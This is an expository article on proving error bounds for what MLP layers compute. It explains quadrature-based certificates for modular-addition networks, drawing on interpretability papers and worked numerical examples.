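# Certifying what neural network layers compute with error bounds from numerical analysis

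## What it means to certify a layer, and the background needed

Certifying a neural network layer means proving a limit, called a certificate, on how far the layer's output can differ from a stated mathematical function for every input in a stated set. This combines interpretability research, the study of what trained networks compute, with numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics concerned with approximate calculation and the size of its errors. Once a researcher concludes that a layer computes a known function, the aim is to prove how far the layer can depart from that function on any input without testing every input. This is possible for at least one small network, though the proved limit is loose.

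### Layers and circuits

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training automatically adjusts the constants in those steps, called weights, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody writes down the algorithm that results.

The part of the network at issue here is the MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). Each neuron in the layer takes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. Here that function is ReLU, max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so that its graph has a kink (a sudden change of slope) at zero. Each output of the layer is then a weighted sum over all the neurons. For an input vector x, output j is

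MLPⱼ(x) = Σᵢ vⱼᵢ · ReLU(uᵢ · x),

where uᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i and vⱼᵢ is the weight from neuron i to output j. Without the ReLU, the two rounds of sums would collapse into one and there would be little to explain.

Today's language models contain many such layers. Most of these models are transformers, which Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe as stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention sublayer, which moves information between the words or word-pieces of a text, and an MLP, which transforms each one separately. They write that attention can usually be interpreted directly, but the MLP cannot, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs.

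Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer such networks into parts that a person can understand. Much of this work involves looking for circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, meaning a selection of its components and connections, that researchers hypothesise drives the network's behaviour on a task. A proposed circuit is therefore a claim that needs support.

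### Sampling, enumeration and proof

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by sampling. They run the network on some inputs, compare it with the circuit, and report how well the two agree, often as a single faithfulness score. This takes little compute and works on networks of any size, but it guarantees nothing about untested inputs. Hadad and colleagues found that in image-recognition networks, arbitrarily small changes to the input could make circuits that had passed a sampled test disagree with the network. Deliberately searching for inputs that cause large errors is a harder test, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. An upper bound requires a proof. Ladner and Althoff compute both bounds for networks that stand in for parts of a language model, and the true worst case lies between them.

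Enumeration means running every possible input. When the number of inputs is finite, this gives an exact result and counts as a proof, though a long one, but it can require a lot of computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Checking all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, took roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and four numbers was the longest input they could check this way. Enumeration is impossible when inputs vary continuously.

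The remaining option is to reason from the weights, so that one calculation covers many inputs. For the same task, Gross and colleagues used the network's internal structure to construct a proof that needed about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer than enumeration. The proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent, whereas enumeration had shown that the true figure was 99.92 per cent.

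### Quadrature, and two kinds of error figure

Quadrature means approximating an integral, the area under a curve, by a weighted sum of the function's values at chosen points, called nodes. For example, the area under f(x) = x² between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/3. To approximate it, we can divide the interval into four strips of equal width, put a node in the middle of each, and draw a rectangle on each strip as high as the curve is at that node.

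| Node | Height of curve | Width | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| 0.375 | 0.141 | 0.25 | 0.035 |
| 0.625 | 0.391 | 0.25 | 0.098 |
| 0.875 | 0.766 | 0.25 | 0.191 |

The rectangles add up to 0.328, which differs from the true area by about 0.005. When the true area is unknown, we can still bound the error with the Lipschitz constant, a function's steepest slope, which is 2 for this curve. At a distance d from a node, the curve can differ from the top of the rectangle by at most 2d. Integrating this maximum difference gives an error of at most 0.031 for each strip and 0.125 for all four together.

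That limit is correct but about 24 times larger than the actual error. The curve runs below the rectangle on one side of each node and above it on the other, so the two errors nearly cancel. A limit calculated from the steepest slope alone cannot account for this cancellation.

The figure 0.125 is an a priori bound, which means it can be computed from the function's smoothness and the number of nodes without looking at the particular result. With n equal strips, central nodes and Lipschitz constant L, the bound on an interval of length 1 is L/(4n), so doubling the number of strips halves it. An a posteriori bound uses the particular result. For example, if the nodes turn out to be slightly off centre, at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, redoing the sum with those positions raises the bound to 0.130, even though the actual error falls to 0.002.

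An error estimate is different from both of these figures. A common way to estimate the error of a quadrature is to repeat it with twice as many strips and see how much the answer changes. This usually works, but it can fail completely. The function sin²(16πx) is zero at the midpoints of both four and eight equal strips. Both calculations give an area of 0, so the estimated error is 0, but the true area is 1/2. An error bound cannot be wrong in this way, but it can be vacuous, meaning too loose to add anything to what is already known. The Lipschitz constant of this function is about 50, which gives a bound of about 3.1 for four strips. This bound is vacuous because a function that stays between 0 and 1 cannot have an area above 1 on this interval.

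The last stage of an MLP layer is also a weighted sum. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports a network in which that sum approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle. Training determines where the nodes fall and how wide the rectangles are, and it does not space the nodes evenly, so a bound for this layer must be a posteriori.

### Adding two numbers modulo 59

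Their network does modular addition. It takes two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and returns the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. For each of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs, the network produces 59 scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer c. Its answer is the candidate with the highest score. Yip and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points and studied one in detail. That network answers all 3,481 pairs correctly.

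The network is a transformer with a single block, whose MLP layer has 512 ReLU neurons. In an ordinary transformer the attention weights depend on the input. Here the researchers fixed them at one half, so that the MLP layer receives, apart from some small extra terms, the plain average of a vector for a and a vector for b. This constant attention makes the network close to a bare MLP, which is why it suits the purpose. (Readers who go to the papers should know that "attention rate 0" means constant attention in the work that introduced the term, and that Yip and colleagues print the two ends of the scale the other way round.)

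Modular addition became a standard test case through Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, who studied a transformer with ordinary attention that added numbers modulo 113. They called the algorithm they found Fourier multiplication. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, renamed it the clock, because it works like a clock face: a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, and one can find this by adding angles. The network places a on a circle as the point (cos ka, sin ka), and b likewise. The number k is a frequency, a whole-number multiple of 2π/p, where p is the modulus. The network then multiplies coordinates to add the angles, using identities such as

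cos k(a + b) = cos ka · cos kb − sin ka · sin kb.

The network gives each candidate c the score cos k(a + b − c), which is largest when c is the right answer. It adds these scores over several frequencies k, so they reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Multiplying two inputs is something attention can do. With constant attention that route is closed, and Zhong and colleagues found that such networks learned a different procedure, which they named the pizza. It has four steps:

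1. Place a and b on a circle as (cos ka, sin ka) and (cos kb, sin kb), for each of a few frequencies k.
2. Average the two points. The result is cos(k(a − b)/2) times the point (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2)), which lies inside the circle and points along half the angle wanted.
3. Double the angle. The MLP layer turns the averaged point into |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · (cos k(a + b), sin k(a + b)).
4. Score each candidate c by |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos k(a + b − c), and add the scores over the frequencies.

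A twelve-hour clock shows why the doubling matters. If the number t sits at an angle of 30t degrees, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The point halfway between them lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way out from the centre. Doubling that angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock, which is the correct sum of 10 and 3 on the clock. Halving the summed angle of 390° gives 195°, directly opposite 15°, but doubling either angle gives 30°. So the network does not need to compute which side of the centre the midpoint is on. An absolute value similarly removes a sign, and two ReLU neurons can produce one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

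The drawback of the pizza method is the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is absent from the clock method. When a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint. Since 59 is odd, no pair is exactly opposite, but many come close and get weak scores. Using several frequencies fixes most of this, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one of their pizza networks to a single circle, it answered 32.8 per cent of pairs correctly; with three circles, it answered 91.4 per cent correctly.

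Later work has questioned whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared networks with constant and trainable attention and found that the inputs to the ReLUs have equivalent geometry. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise reports that both are instances of one abstract algorithm. This question matters little for the network modulo 59, because its attention is constant and the newer work confirms the averaging in step 2.

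### The step nobody had explained

Step 3, however, describes what the MLP layer outputs without explaining how 512 neurons, each of which only replaces negative numbers with zero, can together double an angle.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence about the output of their own MLP layer. When they combined the neurons' activity along each of the ten directions that the final scores depend on, a single sine or cosine of k(a + b) accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas, and the network's loss (its training error) rose by only 3 per cent. These measurements don't show how the layer produces its output. Zhong and colleagues went somewhat further in their appendices, pointing out that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, which would double an angle, although the two differ by as much as 0.17. For a related network, they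 wrote out the weights of the 44 neurons serving one circle and plotted their combined output, which closely follows a cosine of the doubled angle. The plot is convincing evidence of that match, but it does not explain why those 44 sets of weights should add up to a cosine, and it puts no limit on the error.

As recently as June 2026, *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a workshop paper on modular multiplication, described the algorithm for addition as "fully reverse-engineered". Yip and colleagues had already objected that the MLP layer remained a black box, and they seem to be right about that layer. In an earlier version of their work, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) also argue against treating neurons as on-off switches that detect features, since many neurons in this layer combine to produce one continuous quantity.

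Yip and colleagues use compression as their standard for having explained the layer. Running an MLP layer with 512 neurons and vectors of length 128 on all 3,481 pairs takes about 3,481 × 512 × 128 operations, or 228 million. They count such a check as zero understanding, since the same procedure would work on any layer, even one with random weights. They aim for a number of operations that grows with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, here around 69,000, ignoring constant factors. A proof about the layer can't use many fewer operations, because it has to read each weight at least once. Skipping the rest of the work requires a true fact about the layer that makes that work unnecessary, which is why Gross and colleagues treat the length of a proof as a measure of understanding.

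A computer can go through all 3,481 pairs in moments and get an exact answer, so the shortcut is unnecessary here. The small case lets us check the method by comparing the proved bound with the true error, which we couldn't do on a network too large to enumerate.

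## How a sum over neurons becomes an integral

The weights of such a layer show no obvious pattern as raw numbers. Zhong and colleagues, for example, wrote out 44 neurons, and Yip and colleagues reproduced the list on a poster. Each neuron receives the averaged point from step 2 of the pizza method as coordinates x and y. The first neuron computes ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253) and has an output weight of 1.326. The eighth computes ReLU(−0.443x + 1.336y + 0.159) and has an output weight of 1.255. These two neurons have nearly opposite input weights but similar output weights.

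### Weights as waves

Polar coordinates explain the coincidence. If the averaged point lies in direction u, then 0.530x − 1.135y is proportional to 1.25 · cos(u + 65°). The neuron's amplitude, 1.25, sets how strongly it responds, and its phase, 65°, sets the direction it responds to most. The eighth neuron has amplitude 1.41 and phase 252°. Doubling the phases gives 130° and 504°, which are only 14° apart because 504° is the same direction as 144°. So if a neuron's output weight depends on twice its phase, these two neurons should have similar output weights, and they do.

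Yip and colleagues rewrote all 512 neurons of their network modulo 59 in this form. Each neuron has 59 input weights, one for each value of a (and the same 59 for b), and 59 output weights, one for each candidate answer c. Any list of 59 numbers is a sum of a constant and 29 waves of different frequencies, so the rewriting is always possible. In this network, however, one wave is nearly enough:

input weight for a ≈ rᵢ · cos(ka + φᵢ), output weight for c ≈ r′ᵢ · cos(kc + ψᵢ).

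For most neurons, the largest wave in the input accounts for more than 96 per cent of the input's variation, and the largest wave in the output weights accounts for more than 98 per cent of the weights' variation. These two waves almost always have the same frequency, so the neurons fall into four groups, with frequencies of 12, 18, 21 and 22 times 2π/59.

Within a group, the output phase ψᵢ is almost exactly twice the input phase φᵢ. For frequency 12, a straight line fits this relation with an R² above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The input phases lie all around the circle, with a mean gap between neighbours of 0.054 radians, or about 3°, which implies roughly 116 neurons in the group. Yip and colleagues fairly describe these phases as roughly uniform, but they are not evenly spaced. The standard deviation of the gaps is 0.049 radians, close to the mean, as it would be for points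 scattered around the circle at random.

### From the sum to the integral

Consider the neurons of one frequency k. Each takes the average of its wave at a and its wave at b, which is

½cos(ka + φᵢ) + ½cos(kb + φᵢ) = cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ).

The first factor on the right is the same for every neuron in the group. Its size can move outside the ReLU, because ReLU(mx) = m · ReLU(x) for any positive m, and it becomes the pizza method's factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. Leaving that factor and its sign aside for a moment, and writing s for k(a + b)/2 and t for kc, the group adds this to the score of candidate c:

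Σᵢ wᵢ · ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ)) · cos(t + 2φᵢ), where wᵢ = rᵢ · r′ᵢ.

Only φᵢ and wᵢ differ from one neuron to the next. Each term is therefore the height of a single curve at the node φᵢ, multiplied by a width wᵢ. After rescaling the widths so that they add up to 2π, the sum is a quadrature for

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ, taken from −π to π.

For example, suppose a layer has eight neurons with evenly spaced phases, so each neuron has a width of 2π/8, or about 0.785. Suppose also that a + b and c are both 0, so c is the right answer and s and t are both 0.

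| Phase φ | ReLU(cos φ) | cos 2φ | Area of each rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5° and −22.5° | 0.924 | 0.707 | 0.513 |
| 67.5° and −67.5° | 0.383 | −0.707 | −0.213 |
| 112.5° and −112.5° | 0 | −0.707 | 0 |
| 157.5° and −157.5° | 0 | 0.707 | 0 |

The eight areas add up to 0.60, while the exact integral is 2/3. For a wrong candidate with kc half a turn away, every area changes sign and the total is −0.60. The error depends on the input. If s is 22.5° instead of 0, the same eight neurons give a total of 0.785 for the right candidate, which is too high instead of too low.

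The exact value comes from an identity that Yip and colleagues derive:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(2s − t).

The proof takes four steps:

1. Substitute θ = s + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ + t − 2s). The range of integration shifts by s, but this changes nothing, because the integrand repeats every full turn.
2. Expand that cosine as cos(t − 2s) · cos 2θ − sin(t − 2s) · sin 2θ.
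3. Drop the sine term. ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ, whereas sin 2θ changes sign, so their product integrates to zero.
4. Integrate what remains. ReLU(cos θ) is zero outside the range from −π/2 to π/2, and inside it cos θ · cos 2θ equals ½(cos θ + cos 3θ). The integral of cos θ over that range is 2 and the integral of cos 3θ is −2/3, so the result is ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3.

Since 2s − t is k(a + b − c), the integral is (2/3) · cos k(a + b − c), which is the score the pizza method requires. The 2φ in the output weights doubles the angle s.

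The sign of cos(k(a − b)/2), set aside earlier, doesn't affect the answer. When it is negative, the ReLU receives −cos(s + φ), which equals cos(s + π + φ). This replaces s with s + π, so 2s increases by 2π, a full turn that leaves the angle unchanged.

### Which half of the ReLU does the work

A ReLU is the sum of a linear half and an absolute-value half: ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The linear half contributes

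½cos(s + φ) · cos(t + 2φ) = ¼cos(t − s + φ) + ¼cos(t + s + 3φ).

As φ goes once around the circle, these two waves complete one and three full cycles, so both integrate to zero. For the absolute-value half, the substitution above leaves cos(2s − t) times ½∫|cos θ| · cos 2θ dθ. The parts of the circle where cos θ is positive and where it is negative each contribute 2/3 to the integral, so this half gives ½ · 4/3 = 2/3, which is the whole answer. An appendix of Yip and colleagues' paper swaps the values for the two halves, although the text beside them correctly gives the linear half as zero. In a real layer, with finitely many neurons and small extra waves at secondary frequencies, the linear half does not vanish completely.

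An experiment on a different network supports this split. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention to add modulo 23. They then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. The network still answered every pair correctly with |x|, x² or x⁴, but its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent with x or x³, the same as guessing among 23 answers.

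The derivation predicts this result. Its first three steps use only the fact that cos θ is the same at θ and −θ, so they hold for any function g in place of ReLU, and the score becomes cos(2s − t) multiplied by ∫g(cos θ) · cos 2θ dθ. The integral is 4/3 for |x| and π/2 for both x² and x⁴, but zero for x and x³. This agreement is better evidence for the explanation than a close fit between curves, because He and colleagues changed the activation function, which is essential to the explanation, and the network failed or kept working as predicted.

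### The infinite-width lens

Yip and colleagues generalise the method into a recipe that they call the infinite-width lens. The aim is to replace a layer's sum over neurons with an integral that someone can solve exactly:

MLPⱼ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · f(x; ξᵢ) ≈ Z · ∫ f(x; ξ) dξ = F(x).

Here ξᵢ is a number that identifies neuron i, f is a function that all the neurons share, and Z is a constant. In the addition network, ξᵢ is the phase φᵢ. The recipe has three conditions:

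1. A single variable ξ indexes the neurons, at least within each group.
2. The weight wᵢ is roughly proportional to the gap around neuron i, measured as half the distance between its two neighbours.
3. Neighbouring neurons behave alike on every input, meaning that the difference between f(x; ξᵢ) and f(x; ξᵢ₋₁) is small for all x.

Without such conditions, calling a layer an integral would explain nothing about what it computes. *Neural network integral representations with the ReLU activation function* (2019) points out that any layer with m neurons is already an integral over a measure concentrated on m points. This is true even of a layer with random weights.

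Each neuron in the addition network has an input phase φᵢ and an output phase ψᵢ, so describing it would generally take two numbers. Because ψᵢ = 2φᵢ, one number is enough, and we can order the neurons by φᵢ and draw them as rectangles under a single curve. If the two phases were unrelated and both spread evenly, the contributions to every candidate would average out to zero.

Neighbours are similar because the slope of that curve never exceeds 2 in absolute value, whatever a, b and c are. Across the average gap of 0.054, the curve's height therefore changes by at most 0.11, while its heights range between −1 and 1.

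The match between weights and gaps is the weakest part of the interpretation. When Yip and colleagues centred each rectangle on its neuron's phase, the rectangles covered some parts of the circle too densely and others too thinly. The dense and thin parts are often next to each other, and their errors partly cancel. The researchers had no efficient way to account for this cancellation, which is one reason their proven bound is much larger than the actual error.

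### How often the pattern appears

A regularity in one network could be an accident of its starting weights. Yip and colleagues therefore repeated their checks on all 151 networks they had trained. Most had between three and five main frequencies.

In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, not counting neurons whose largest component was a constant. In another 27, fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons were exceptions. The remaining checks covered only the 100. In 78 of them, just over half of the original 151, the doubled phase appeared with an R² above 0.9 at every main frequency. In 54, the phases passed the test for roughly even spacing, which required the mean gap to be larger than the standard deviation of the gaps.

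That last count is only weak evidence against the quadrature reading, because the test is a poor guide to how well the sum approximates the integral. Randomly scattered phases sit close to the test's threshold, so a network can pass or fail by a small margin. Direct measurements of the integration error are more encouraging. Across the 100 networks, all the measured errors were below 0.1, relative to the typical size of the integral, in 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency (82 per cent).

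The sum can be close to the integral even when the phases are unevenly spaced, because the curve consists mostly of slow waves. If the neurons have equal weights, the error depends on the averages of cos mφᵢ and sin mφᵢ over the group, mainly for m from 1 to 4. The linear half of the ReLU contributes the terms with m = 1 and 3, and the absolute-value half contributes those with m = 2 and 4, plus smaller terms at higher even m. These averages can be near zero even if the phases cluster locally. He et al. found that all the averages for m from 1 to 4 were close to zero in their own network.

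Chance alone would probably not produce such a good balance. With equal weights and 116 phases drawn at random, the error in the absolute-value half would typically be about a fifth of the integral's peak value. For the network modulo 59, the measured errors are 3 to 5 per cent of the integral's average size. Training seems to have arranged the phases and weights so that their errors cancel, even though the gaps look nearly random.

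### Why training doubles the phase

He and colleagues also propose an explanation for the doubled phase. The activity of a neuron with phase φ, averaged over all pairs whose correct answer is j, is close to a multiple of |cos(kj/2 + φ)|. The main wave in that function is cos(kj + 2φ). Training raises the neuron's output weight for j when the neuron is active on pairs whose answer is j, so the output weights take on the shape of this wave, including its phase of 2φ.

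For ReLU, they derive this in the limit of a large modulus, for a neuron that already has a single frequency. To explain how a neuron comes to have one frequency, they analyse a simpler network with x² in place of ReLU and small starting weights. The frequencies within a neuron grow separately in this network, and one that starts with larger weights and phases closer to the doubled relation grows faster and eventually dominates the neuron.

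Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive a similar relation from the statistics of the training data, without first assuming waves. In their network, each of the two inputs has its own phase, and the output phase approaches the sum of the input phases. Their derivation requires an activation function that is smooth near zero, which rules out ReLU. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same additive relation in a network of 1,024 neurons trained on a generalised form of modular addition.

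The pattern is not inevitable. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that training a single neuron on the task does not always produce a single frequency, and the 51 networks described earlier failed the strict frequency test. Anyone who wants to certify a layer therefore has to check that layer's weights for the pattern.

### The older idea of sampling an integral

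Mathematicians had long treated wide layers as approximate integrals. Bach (2015), in *On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions*, studies functions of the form

f(x) = ∫ g(v) · φ(v, x) dτ(v).

Here v identifies a neuron, φ(v, x) is that neuron's output on input x, g(v) is its output weight, and τ is a probability distribution over neurons. A finite layer can be built by drawing n neurons at random from τ and giving each the output weight g(vᵢ)/n. The expected squared error, averaged over inputs, then falls in proportion to 1/n, so the typical error falls as 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many neurons. One of Bach's examples is a layer of ReLU neurons with random input weights.

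Bach also shows that choosing the distribution and the output weights more carefully can reduce the error faster, and that a large class of quadrature rules is a special case of such layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the same argument as a standard way to prove that finite networks can approximate functions. One writes the function as an average over infinitely many neurons, then samples some of them.

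For modular addition, Gromov had already used random phases to construct a working network by hand in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), with x² as the activation function. Each neuron has one random phase for a and another for b, and its output phase is their sum. Expanding the square gives several waves. The phases cancel in the wave that depends on a + b − c, so that wave adds up across neurons. The other waves keep random phases and shrink relative to the total as the layer gets wider. The same weights work with ReLU in a wider layer. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that similar ReLU layers with random phases almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the width goes to infinity, whether their weights follow cosines or square waves.

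Yip and colleagues object that Gromov did not give enough evidence that trained networks follow the formula. This seems a little harsh, since Gromov's histograms show the trained phases clustering around the predicted relation, although histograms don't bound the error. Gromov also found that trained networks were more accurate than networks of the same width with random phases, because training tuned the phases to cancel better.

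The older theory also starts with a known function and derives how many neurons a layer would need to approximate it. Its sampling results describe the average outcome over many random draws. Yip and colleagues instead start with a trained layer and look for the integral it approximates. An average over random draws cannot certify a single fixed layer, so the layer's bound has to be a posteriori.

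## Bounding the error from the trained weights

Once training stops, a layer's phases and weights are fixed numbers, and a bound on its integration error can use them directly. Yip and colleagues bound one frequency group at a time. They bound only the absolute-value half of the ReLU, since that half produces the whole answer. Leaving out its factor of ½, the curve is

h(φ) = |cos(s + φ)| · cos(t + 2φ),

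where s is k(a + b)/2 and t is kc, as before. Its integral over a full turn is (4/3) · cos k(a + b − c). The error is the difference between this integral and the neurons' weighted sum, Σᵢ wᵢ · h(φᵢ).

Multiplying the linear half's weights together gives a single 59 × 59 table. The sum of the table's columns for a and b is that half's exact contribution to the scores, so no integral is needed.

### From phases to a bound

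The procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the group's neurons by phase.
2. Rescale their weights to add up to 2π, a full turn. Give each neuron a rectangle as wide as its weight, and lay the rectangles side by side in sorted order, so that they exactly fill the circle.
3. Bound the error of each rectangle. At a point x inside neuron i's rectangle, the curve differs from the rectangle's height, h(φᵢ), by at most L · |x − φᵢ|, where L is the curve's steepest slope. Integrate this over the width of the rectangle.
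4. Add up the results for all the neurons.
5. Slide the whole row of rectangles around the circle to the position that gives the smallest total.

Sliding is allowed because the curve repeats after a full turn, so the integration can start anywhere. Every position gives a valid bound, but a poor choice gives a looser one.

If the edges of a rectangle lie at distances p and q from its node, the integral of |x − φᵢ| in step 3 is ½(p² + q²) when the node is inside the rectangle and ½|p² − q²| when it is outside. Yip and colleagues' paper starts from the correct integral but swaps these two formulas. A node can lie outside its rectangle because the rectangles can't overlap, so where many phases crowd together, their rectangles have to spread into emptier parts of the circle.

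For example, suppose four neurons with equal weights sit at 1, 2, 7 and 10 o'clock on a twelve-hour clock. Each rectangle is then three hours wide. If the first one starts at 12 o'clock, the neuron at 2 gets the rectangle from 3 to 6, and the total is 15. Sliding all the rectangles back by one hour gives the best position:

| Neuron | Rectangle | Distances to its edges | Integral of the distance |
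|---|---|---|---|
| 1 o'clock | 11 to 2 | 2 and 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 o'clock | 2 to 5 | 0 and 3 | 4.5 |
| 7 o'clock | 5 to 8 | 2 and 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 o'clock | 8 to 11 | 2 and 1 | 2.5 |

The total is now 12, and multiplying it by the steepest slope gives the bound. Four evenly spaced neurons would have a total of 9.

### Why one slope covers every input

The curve h changes with a, b and c, so its steepest slope could in principle change too. In fact it never exceeds 2. To prove this, write θ for s + φ and β for t + 2φ. Wherever cos θ is not zero, the product rule gives

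h′(φ) = ± sin θ · cos β − 2|cos θ| · sin β,

with the sign depending on whether cos θ is negative or positive. An expression of the form A cos β + B sin β is never larger in size than √(A² + B²). Here that is

√(sin²θ + 4cos²θ) = √(1 + 3cos²θ) ≤ 2.

At the kinks, where cos θ = 0, the slope jumps between two values, neither larger than 1 in absolute value. The curve is continuous, so it can't change faster than 2 across a kink either, and L = 2 holds everywhere.

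The inputs and the candidate answer enter the calculation only through s and t, neither of which appears in the final limit. The bound is therefore twice a sum that depends only on the phases and weights, so the same sum covers all 59³ = 205,379 combinations of a, b and c.

Once the neurons are sorted, computing the bound takes a single pass over them. Sorting takes slightly more than linear time, but a certificate can list the neurons in sorted order, and checking the list takes only one more pass. Yip and colleagues include such an ordering among the parameters they propose for a full description of the network.

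The trained output phases ψᵢ also differ slightly from 2φᵢ. A cosine changes by no more than its angle does, and |cos(s + φᵢ)| is at most 1, so replacing ψᵢ with 2φᵢ changes the weighted sum by at most Σᵢ wᵢ · |ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|. Yip and colleagues add this second term, which is also the same for every input, to the bound.

### Folding the circle in half

The curve h repeats every half turn. Adding π to φ reverses the sign of cos(s + φ), but the absolute value removes this change. It also adds a full turn to 2φ, which leaves the second cosine unchanged. Two neurons whose phases differ by π therefore give the same height.

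Yip and colleagues use this to tighten the bound. They move every phase into one half of the circle, halve the widths of the rectangles, run the same procedure on the half circle and double the result. In the clock example, the neurons at 7 and 10 o'clock move to 1 and 4, and the rectangles become an hour and a half wide. The best total for the half circle is about 4.2, which doubles to about 8.3 before rounding, compared with 12 for the full circle.

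The gain depends on where the moved phases land. If 116 phases are evenly spaced, each moved phase lands exactly on its opposite and the bound stays the same. With 117 evenly spaced phases, the two halves interleave and the bound is half as large. The trained phases fall between these cases. For frequency 12, folding lowers the slope part of the bound from 0.59 to 0.46.

### The bounds and the measured errors

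The proved bounds for the four frequencies of the network modulo 59 are well below 1 but many times larger than the measured errors. Small mismatches in the table come from rounding.

| Frequency | Slope bound, full circle | Slope bound, folded | Phase mismatch | Folded total | Relative bound | Measured relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
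| 18 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 21 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 22 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The relative bounds are 11 to 16 times larger than the errors that Yip and colleagues found by checking every input. For frequency 12, the output phases are off by only about 1.3° on average, but this mismatch accounts for nearly a quarter of the total bound.

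"Relative" here means relative to the average size of the integral over all inputs, which is 4/3 · 2/π, or 0.85, rather than to the integral for a particular input. For the right candidate, the integral is 4/3, and a possible error of 0.59 is 44 per cent of it. For a candidate where k(a + b − c) is close to a quarter turn, the integral can be as small as 0.035, and the same possible error is about 17 times the integral. A relative bound below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee the sign of every contribution, let alone the network's final answer.

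Yip and colleagues count a relative bound as non-vacuous if it is below 1, because guessing zero for every integral requires no knowledge of the layer and is wrong by 0.85 on average. In one respect this standard is stricter than necessary, because it compares a worst-case bound with an average error, and the worst-case error of guessing zero is 4/3.

Splitting off the linear half of the ReLU matters for these results. That half integrates to zero, so including it adds possible error without making the integral any larger. Yip and colleagues also bounded the whole ReLU, for which the average integral is only 0.42. The total bound for frequency 12 was then 0.55, which is vacuous by their standard. The other three totals were 0.37, 0.40 and 0.34, or about 80 to 95 per cent of the average integral.

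The method also works on other networks. Yip and colleagues computed bounds for the 100 networks with matching frequencies. For the 82 per cent of network-frequency combinations with small measured errors, the median bound was 0.40, which is 47 per cent of the average integral of 0.85. They also report that 99 per cent of the bounds were below this average.

They conclude that their method gives a non-vacuous bound whenever a layer performs numerical integration. The evidence supports this fairly well, but the median of 0.40 comes from layers they had already found accurate by exhaustive measurement, so it may slightly overstate how well the method works on layers nobody has measured.

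### Where the looseness comes from

Part of the gap comes from uneven spacing. If the 116 or so neurons of frequency 12 had equal weights and evenly spaced phases, each rectangle would be 0.054 wide, with its node in the middle. The slope argument would then bound the error in each rectangle by 2 · (0.027)², or about 0.0015. The bound for all 116 would be 2π²/116, or about 0.17. The same unfolded calculation gives 0.59 for the trained spacing, about three and a half times as much.

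Even 0.17 is about four times the real, unevenly spaced layer's error, roughly 0.04 on this scale, so better spacing alone would not close the gap.

Optimal transport, the theory of how to move material from one arrangement to another with the least work, shows that no other assignment improves on the sorted rectangles. We can picture each neuron's weight as a heap of soil at its phase, and the task as spreading the soil evenly around the circle. The work a plan takes is the amount of soil multiplied by the distance it travels. The sorted rectangles are such a plan, because each heap spreads out over its own rectangle, and the sum in step 4 is the work it takes.

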